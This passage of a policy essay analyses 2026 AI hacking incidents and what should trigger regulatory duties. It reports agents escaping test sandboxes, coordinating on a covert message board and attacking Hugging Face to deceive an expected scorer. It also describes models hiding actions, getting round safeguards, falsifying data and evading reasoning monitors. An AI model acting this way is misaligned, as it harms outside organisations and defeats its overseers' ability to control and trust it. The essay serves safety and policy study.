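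Both of Graham's descriptions are accurate, because an agent can have a great deal of autonomy in execution, taking many steps without a person, and none in its choice of goal. Similarly, a locksmith who believes a burglar's story about lost keys may do nine-tenths of the work of a break-in without help, but the burglar chose the house. Claude had the same kind of autonomy in GTG-1002.

The share of tasks that Claude automated is therefore a poor measure of who was in control. Claude would not have attacked anyone without its human operators. The 10% to 20% of tasks they did themselves included the decisions that made the campaign an attack. They named the targets, allowed Claude to move from surveying a system to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

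Autonomy in execution still matters for misuse. If one person can do the work of ten, small groups can run large campaigns and large groups can go after more targets. That raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. But autonomy in execution isn't evidence that Claude would start an attack unasked, and quoting "without substantial human intervention" as a warning about rogue AI misreads the case.

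Hassan and Ernst's questions to Cairncross were all about misuse. They asked whether the group had targeted the United States, how other agencies had responded, whether the White House knew of similar incidents, and how he would work with AI companies to limit the use of their products in cyberattacks. Their word "autonomous" is misleading only if someone quotes it without their reference to foreign adversaries.

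GTG-1002 also shows that a remedy for rogue AI can be badly suited to a case of misuse. The blackmail study recommended that a person approve any irreversible action by an agent. In GTG-1002, Claude asked for approval before the most serious steps, but the people who gave it were the spies themselves.

### When a test reaches real organisations

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are harder to classify. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, models including Mythos 5 attacked real organisations. People who run a test of hacking skill do order a model to attack something, but they don't want anyone outside the test to be harmed.

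In a hypothetical evaluation, a tester makes up a company for a hacking exercise and gives it a web address without noticing that the address belongs to a real firm. The test machine is still connected to the internet. An agent told to break into the company at that address will attack the real firm while following its instructions exactly.

The tester can prevent that accident without improving the model's values by using addresses that cannot exist outside the test, disconnecting the machine from the internet, and having a colleague check the configuration before the run starts. Banning accounts would not help, because the user is the developer's own employee.

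A configuration error explains how an agent could reach real systems, but it fully explains the attack only if the agent could not have known they were real. If an agent finds genuine customer records, remarks that they look genuine and carries on, it has also shown a harmful tendency, and the developer needs to change the agent's training as well as the test. Investigators should therefore establish when the agent could first have known the systems were real and what it did next.

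### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the third intrusion, was the first to report it. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. It did not know which model was behind the intrusion, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both explanations involve a human attacker. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

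To the victim, then, an attack that nobody had ordered looked the same as one that somebody had. A legislator acting on what was known on 16 July would have chosen measures against misuse. Only the developer's records could show who, if anyone, had ordered the attack, which is a strong reason to require developers to keep such records and report incidents.

OpenAI described the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents ran in isolated environments that were supposed to control their internet access.

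Most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for two months:

- On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task with links it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through a shared store of software packages, and failed.
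- On 12 May another agent used the same store to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the store became an improvised message board.
- By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, partly with information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store in this way. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
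- On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, closed the holes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

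On 8 July agents discovered a new way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used the main board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

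The attackers ran their own commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

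Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI discovered the intrusion through an alert it received on 19 July about an attack on its own systems. It connected that attack to the one on Hugging Face the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

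### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They read the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Their descriptions of what an agent wanted or believed rely on that written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced the behaviour.

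ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into with the specified flaw, though nobody had planned to include impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of meeting on the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted the flags and passed. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents spent most of the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

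Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer. Many also gave other reasons: 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 were looking for passwords or shared equipment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely.

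The remedy depends on the agents' motive. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the benchmark answers when they attacked. Forlini notes that earlier media accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by keeping the answers out of reach, but the agents continued the attack when they already had them.

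The agents often recognised that they were doing something they should not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Such restraint was rare, and no agent alerted a human. Some agents also hid parts of what they did, mostly to deceive the automated scorer and much less often people.

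OpenAI set the goal of solving the exercises and told the agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target and pursued it despite that instruction. In 25 of the 100 cases, an agent joined at least partly because another agent had assigned it work or because the agents had divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated such assignments as instructions, although no person had given them. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations.

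The agents showed only limited autonomy in choosing goals, because they were still trying to pass a test that people had set. Even that is dangerous, because an agent can harm strangers by breaking into their computers to achieve a goal it was given.

Nobody at OpenAI had designed these exercises to tempt the agents into attacking another company, so the case also avoids one criticism that critics made of the blackmail experiments, that researchers had written the story to produce the behaviour. Awareness of being tested seemed to restrain Claude in the blackmail study, but it did not restrain the OpenAI agents, which attacked the other company in order to pass the test.

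### What six days of investigation could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They worked from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

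OpenAI also set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read came from its last week. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. It also excluded three questions a regulator would most like answered: how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

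No one could read 1,300 very long records in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that they had lied. Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", as quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators could not question the research model itself, because OpenAI had locked it away. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check the investigators' claim that the limits were clear.

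Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The investigators studied the agents that found the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 90% figure is not the chance that an agent taking ExploitGym would attack Hugging Face. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 (an invented figure), the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. Some of the others may have cheated in other ways, and many had tasks they could solve honestly.

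Even 2% would be a poor predictor of the next test's result, because the 700 agents influenced one another. They shared passwords, tools and encouragement, and one reasoned that it should continue because "peers" were doing it. If the first agent had not found the board, perhaps none of them would have reached Hugging Face. A developer could run the same test ten times and see a large attack in one run and nothing in the others.

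OpenAI's own account and the traces that Hugging Face found on its servers both support the main finding, that hundreds of agents attacked a real company without any person telling them to. These limits do not cast doubt on that finding, but they matter for estimating how often agents will behave like this.

### Similar skills, different remedies

In both the GTG-1002 and Hugging Face attacks, agents surveyed a network, found weaknesses, used stolen or exposed credentials, spread from one machine to others and copied private data. A reader could not tell from those steps alone which attack people had ordered. GTG-1002 relied on known techniques, while the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also discovered previously unreported flaws, but this difference in skill does not explain why either attack happened.

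| | GTG-1002 | Anthropic's evaluations | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people asked for | Break-ins and stolen data | A test | Solutions to exercises, by one permitted method |
| How real organisations became targets | Operators chose them | The test was misconfigured | Agents chose one |
| Did any person want a real attack? | Yes | No | No |
| Who made it public | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
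| Remedies that fit | Detecting and banning accounts | Test design, isolation | Training, monitoring, deployment conditions |

By banning GTG-1002's accounts, Anthropic took its model away from the people who wanted the attacks. But the group had already entered a few victims' systems, and a state agency can open new accounts. Because the group divided its work among many accounts, detection has to find patterns across them. Anthropic said it had improved its classifiers, was developing earlier warning systems for autonomous attacks, and had shared technical traces of the campaign with other developers. These measures make it harder for another group to do the same.

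Graham also used the campaign to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He reasoned that the group had to use an American model, which let Anthropic catch it, because Chinese developers lacked the chips to train an equally good one. This is a legitimate argument about misuse, but it holds only while attackers have no good alternative. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to analyse the attack on its own systems. A developer cannot stop spies from using such a model on their own machines by banning their accounts.

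Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the filters on commercial models had blocked its requests, which were full of real attack code. Filters are a good response to campaigns like GTG-1002, but here they hindered the victim. Developers could avoid this by vetting security teams in advance and loosening the filters for them.

OpenAI had no outside attacker to detect. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

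Changing how models are trained would address the cause most directly. Developers reward models for passing tests, and a model can learn to pass by a method nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI had trained the research agents during the weeks when the improvised message board and the route to the internet were open. Forlini quotes the company as saying that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". This suggests that training reinforced the behavior, although the outside investigators did not examine whether it did. Developers should therefore close such routes during training as well as during tests, and check what their rewards encourage.

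Removing the impossible exercises would also help. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. But developers cannot stop users from assigning impossible tasks. The first agent to try to break out, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet with links it could not open, and office workers will give agents tasks like that every day.

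OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigated and let the run continue. A law that only required developers to monitor their agents would not have changed this. The staff needed a rule stating which findings must stop a run, and someone on duty with the authority to stop it.

Some misuse safeguards would have helped too. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's hacking filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions if they had been on, and OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. A filter that screens an agent's actions can work whether or not a person asked for them. But a tester cannot leave an ordinary hacking filter on during a hacking exercise, because it would block the exercise. The developer needs a monitor that lets agents attack the assigned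 program but stops them when they turn to anything else.

### Why limits on customers would have changed nothing

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that did most of the damage, and the company never planned to sell it. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, at first only to a few trusted partners, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside the company. Identity checks, staged release and account bans apply to a developer's outside users, so they did not cover these agents.

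An order like the one Anthropic received in June would have kept foreign users away from both models but would not have stopped the tests. Withholding the models from the public altogether would not have stopped them either. A rule meant to prevent another such intrusion has to cover the developer's own training runs and tests before release, when the safeguards are often off and the newest models are in use.

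Customer limits may still be justified for the same models on other grounds. The attack showed what these agents can do with their filters off, and a criminal who obtained such agents could order them to do it again. OpenAI warns that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. These risks are a reason to put strong filters on any public version. Those filters protect against attackers like GTG-1002, but they do not apply to a developer's internal tests.

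### Would weaker agents have failed?

Someone could reply that the Hugging Face intrusion should count as evidence of capability. Agents with the same tendencies but less skill would have tried to get out, failed, and given up or crashed, and nobody outside OpenAI would have heard about it.

The events of May support this. The agent with the spreadsheet tried to reach the internet and failed, and 18 days later other agents succeeded. Both attempts show a similar tendency, but agents got out only in the second. The agents improved partly by sharing what they had learned, so a single agent's skill understates what a group can do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

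Any explanation of the damage should therefore include skill, which is also a good basis for deciding how strictly to isolate a model. A model that cannot find new software flaws may be safe in an environment with one shared connection to the outside, but developers should assume that a model that can find them will get through that connection.

But equally skilled agents would have done no harm if they had stopped at the boundary of their task, and at least one agent declined to take part. Comparing the two models could help show how much tendency mattered, because OpenAI describes them as comparable in scale. The research model, trained for persistence, accounted for about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. If OpenAI had launched similar numbers of agents on each model, the gap would suggest that training made a large difference. But OpenAI withheld some of the launch figures,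 so the gap could instead mean that it ran far more agents on the research model.

Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the remaining holes if their motives stay the same. She is probably right about the long run. Better security can still help in the short run, because OpenAI's environment had weaknesses that took no great skill to exploit, such as package store credentials shared by many agents. After the attack, the company removed the store from its research environment and at first denied agents all outside network access. These measures lower the chance that an escape succeeds, whatever the agents are trying to do.

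Better training lowers the chance that agents try to escape, but no developer can yet measure that chance well enough to do without isolation. Isolation makes work slower and less convenient, since agents often need software from outside, and a company that isolates its agents may fall behind one that does not. Rules that bind every developer would remove that disadvantage. Cotra also wants common rules, "enforced uniformly and fairly", but she is aiming for minimum standards that leave models with no incentive to cheat on tests.

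## GPT-6 Astra released with limits, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest threshold for hacking skill in the company's safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had found more deception and more actions that users had not authorised.

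These decisions seem to partly fit the proposal to match policy tools to evidence. A finding about GPT-6 Astra's skill led to limits on its users, and a finding about GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour led OpenAI to withhold it from all customers. But British government testers had also found GPT-6 Astra attacking simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack, and OpenAI released that model.

### What "Critical" means

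OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous skills in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The rules for Critical models therefore cover the company's own researchers as well as its customers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, and meeting either one is enough:

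- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Both conditions concern what a model can do. A model can therefore be Critical even if it never attacks anything without an order, and one that regularly lies to its users can still fall below High.

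OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company acted before it had proof, as it had with ChatGPT agent a year earlier, but this time it obtained proof within four weeks.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into Astra's training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

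### Separate measures for users and for the model

OpenAI adopted safeguards against both misuse of Astra and unauthorised action by the model itself. It limited access to address misuse. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted users, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but blocks attempts to create exploits. OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to give more defenders access later.

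OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. When the company tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so such comparisons probably overstate Astra's improvement.

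OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised action. Whenever Astra uses tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop the task. Users of ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface simply stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

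OpenAI now requires a new version of Astra to pass alignment tests before general use inside the company. Its internal monitor pages staff who can stop a run, a safeguard it needed after the Hugging Face intrusion.

A capability threshold therefore triggered measures against rogue AI as well as misuse, but it doesn't specify how well a Critical model has to behave. OpenAI's stated standard was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the wording AI Lab Watch had criticised as vague. OpenAI needed propensity evidence to judge whether Astra met that standard.

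### Why OpenAI considered Astra better behaved

OpenAI modelled one of its tests on the conditions that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers took the hardest exercises from the same hacking test and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby systems that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra solved the exercise legitimately in only 1.3% of runs, so in nearly all the others it failed without cheating in this way.

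The other tests used more ordinary work. In one, Astra met a warning or a block, such as a refused login, and the testers recorded whether it tried to get round it. In another, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own programmers and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point, while a third model simulated the results of their actions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard on software releases so that it could do what the user had asked.

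The 34 flags amount to a rate of 0.063%. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, which is a good reason to monitor even a model that behaves well in tests.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra was set to reason, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this, and because it had tested Astra for only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

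### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

OpenAI has released much less information about GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed shelving the model after a story in the Wall Street Journal. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which carries Reuters' summary, says that the model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

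*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off" in safety work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes one side of it. The new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Users want that, but an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles may also go past the limits set for it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had also been trained for persistence.

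No published threshold explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework's levels are based on skill, and OpenAI has not disclosed a maximum rate of deception or unauthorised action. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as skilled as its predecessor, in which case the framework would have required OpenAI to minimise the risk of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI publicly said that the model had missed the company's "bar", not that it had crossed a numbered threshold.

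The standard for release may have been that a model do no worse than the one before it. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. GPT-6 Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's behavioural tests. Such a standard is easy to apply, but its strictness depends on how well the previous model behaved. An agent that attacked the planted systems in 40% of runs would have counted as an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked them more often.

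OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, but in September it still applied the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. No rewritten version appears to be public yet, so it is unknown whether the new rules will include criteria for behaviour. Such criteria would be most useful if they named the tests in advance, so that a company could not choose favourable results afterwards, and required outsiders to run some new tests, so that a company could not train a model to pass.

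Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers suited the evidence better than releasing it to vetted users would have, because the model would exceed its instructions as often for a hospital as for a criminal. OpenAI could have offered a version without access to outside tools, but that version would still have produced inaccurate reports and been less suited to the model's main purpose, which was to handle complex tasks with little help.

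Cancelling a release does not restrict a model's use inside the company, however. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The Hugging Face attack came from tests inside the company. OpenAI had partly addressed internal use a few days earlier, when it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions.

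### British tests with the opposite result

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The testers gave it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They recorded whether it carried out a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by tampering with software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could not reach any real system.

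AISI published its findings on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
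| Attacked planted systems during the hardest exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks, under the default rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated programming work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

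OpenAI ran the first five tests in the table, and AISI ran the last. If OpenAI's rule was that a new model must not behave worse than the old one, Astra passed on OpenAI's five tests and failed on AISI's.

Skill may explain part of the reversal. AISI counted completed attacks, which require the model both to try and to succeed. If two models tried equally often, the one better at hacking would have the higher rate. How easily an attack worked also depended on the language models that played the targets, so the rate is weak evidence of success against real defenders.

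But Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, and it never attacked the planted systems in OpenAI's test. Its training had penalised cheating and unauthorised action on other tasks. Perhaps Astra learned to leave alone the systems around an exercise, but not strangers' software on the internet. A developer that had run only one of these tests would have badly misjudged how Astra would behave in the other.

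The results also depended heavily on the instructions. In earlier AISI figures included in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The later report's higher rate of 29.2% may reflect a different mix of scenarios, which is another reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

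Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not say how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets that it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. Attacking them would still violate its instructions, and a model that sometimes misjudges what is real could do the same on a live network.

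### What switching off the classifiers changes

AISI ran these tests without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, which would probably have blocked many of the attacks. Most customers also don't give Astra hacking exercises that it cannot solve. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone while working for an ordinary customer.

The missing classifiers could have blocked the attacks only after Astra had chosen them, so their absence does not explain why Astra attempted them. The tests are therefore evidence of the model's propensities, but they show almost nothing about how well the product's safeguards work. A regulator deciding whether to allow general release would also need to know how many of these attacks get past the filters and monitors that customers' agents run under.

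For anyone running Astra without filters, the rate supports strict control of the network, instructions that state what is out of bounds, and monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect. Instructions are the easiest of these to add, and they reduced the rate thirtyfold in the early figures. But at 2 in 500, a million such runs would still produce 4,000 attacks, so instructions cannot replace network isolation.

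The results also support requiring human approval. Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, by AISI's count, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An agent that asks before it acts is much safer if someone is there to answer and the system blocks the action until they do.

### Attacks on real targets in July

AISI had based the simulation partly on real cases, and it had a real case from its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, described a routine hacking test in which agents from seven models made 122 runs on simulated networks. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents live internet access. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

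Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant harmful code in a public software project and deceive its maintainers, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These samples are very small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 0.1% to 15% even if the runs are treated as independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

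The task contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but included no rules for using the internet. But agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had found attempts to cheat in every model it had checked for this by July. It warned that cheating can also inflate capability scores, since a model may seem to solve a hard problem when it has only exploited the test.

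This incident weakens the argument that agents misbehave this way only in simulations, although AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. The incident cannot confirm the rate for Astra, because Astra took none of the 19 actions.

AISI responded to the causes it found with tighter network controls, live monitoring of tests, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Its general monitoring had detected the July activity only through unusual traffic leaving a test machine, after agents had been acting for several days.

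### Did limiting users address Astra's own tendencies?

Checking AISI's identity could not have prevented the July incident. AISI was a government body, the kind of user that access controls are meant to favour, and the developers trusted it enough to switch off their filters for it, but its agents still targeted real people.

Programmes like Daybreak have the same problem. Vetted defenders get the strongest functions because ordinary filters would block their work, so they run the model under conditions more like AISI's than the public's. Developers could make access conditional on how these users run their agents, for example by requiring isolated networks and monitoring.

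OpenAI addressed Astra's own tendencies with alignment training, and used monitoring as a second layer. It did not claim that limiting users would make the model behave better. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but that monitoring had become less dependable because Astra can better control the reasoning it writes down.

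OpenAI measured that control by asking models to reason under odd constraints, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems and hide it, a specialised monitor with the full record of Astra's actions missed almost nothing. The monitor in everyday use sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

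These are capability results, because the testers told Astra to evade the monitors. They are still mainly relevant to rogue AI, because a model that can evade monitors is more likely to take a harmful action without anyone stopping it. They are a reason to monitor actions as well as written reasoning, and to keep agents isolated in case both kinds of monitoring fail. OpenAI said it would not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it did not publish the limit.

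### The two models since October

GPT-6 Astra has remained in use. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The card's change log had no later entries as of 20 October. OpenAI also pointed to Astra in its reply to the GAO report.

AISI has continued to investigate. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted its attack in July.

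OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since then. It planned to find out why the model had become worse at staying within limits and to keep refining it, so a later version may reach customers under another name.

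## What triggers the duties in AI laws and bills

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's behavior fell short of a standard the company had set for itself. A law has to state in advance which developers owe which duties. The laws passed so far mostly decide this by how much computation the developer used to train a model. Training computation doesn't measure how a model behaves, yet the laws try to prevent loss of control as well as misuse.

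| Instrument | Status | What switches duties on | Risks the duties address |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, tested capability, or a Commission decision | Systemic risks, from misuse or loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Signing, for models with systemic risk; then capability tiers, incidents and changes in behaviour | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
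| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue; certain incidents | Weapons help, unsupervised crimes, evading control |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Signing; no numerical threshold | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking |
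| House audit bill | Proposed July 2026 | Developing one of the most powerful models | Security |
| Thune and Klobuchar bill | In drafting in September 2026 | Not yet public | "Catastrophic risks" |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Announced September 2026 | A model's level of ability | Loss of control |

A cluster of 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

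### The European presumption and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risk, secure their models and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is classified this way if tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

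The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this number as an initial threshold, which regulators should adjust as technology changes and supplement with capability benchmarks. When the Commission assesses an individual model, the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the training data and, again, compute.

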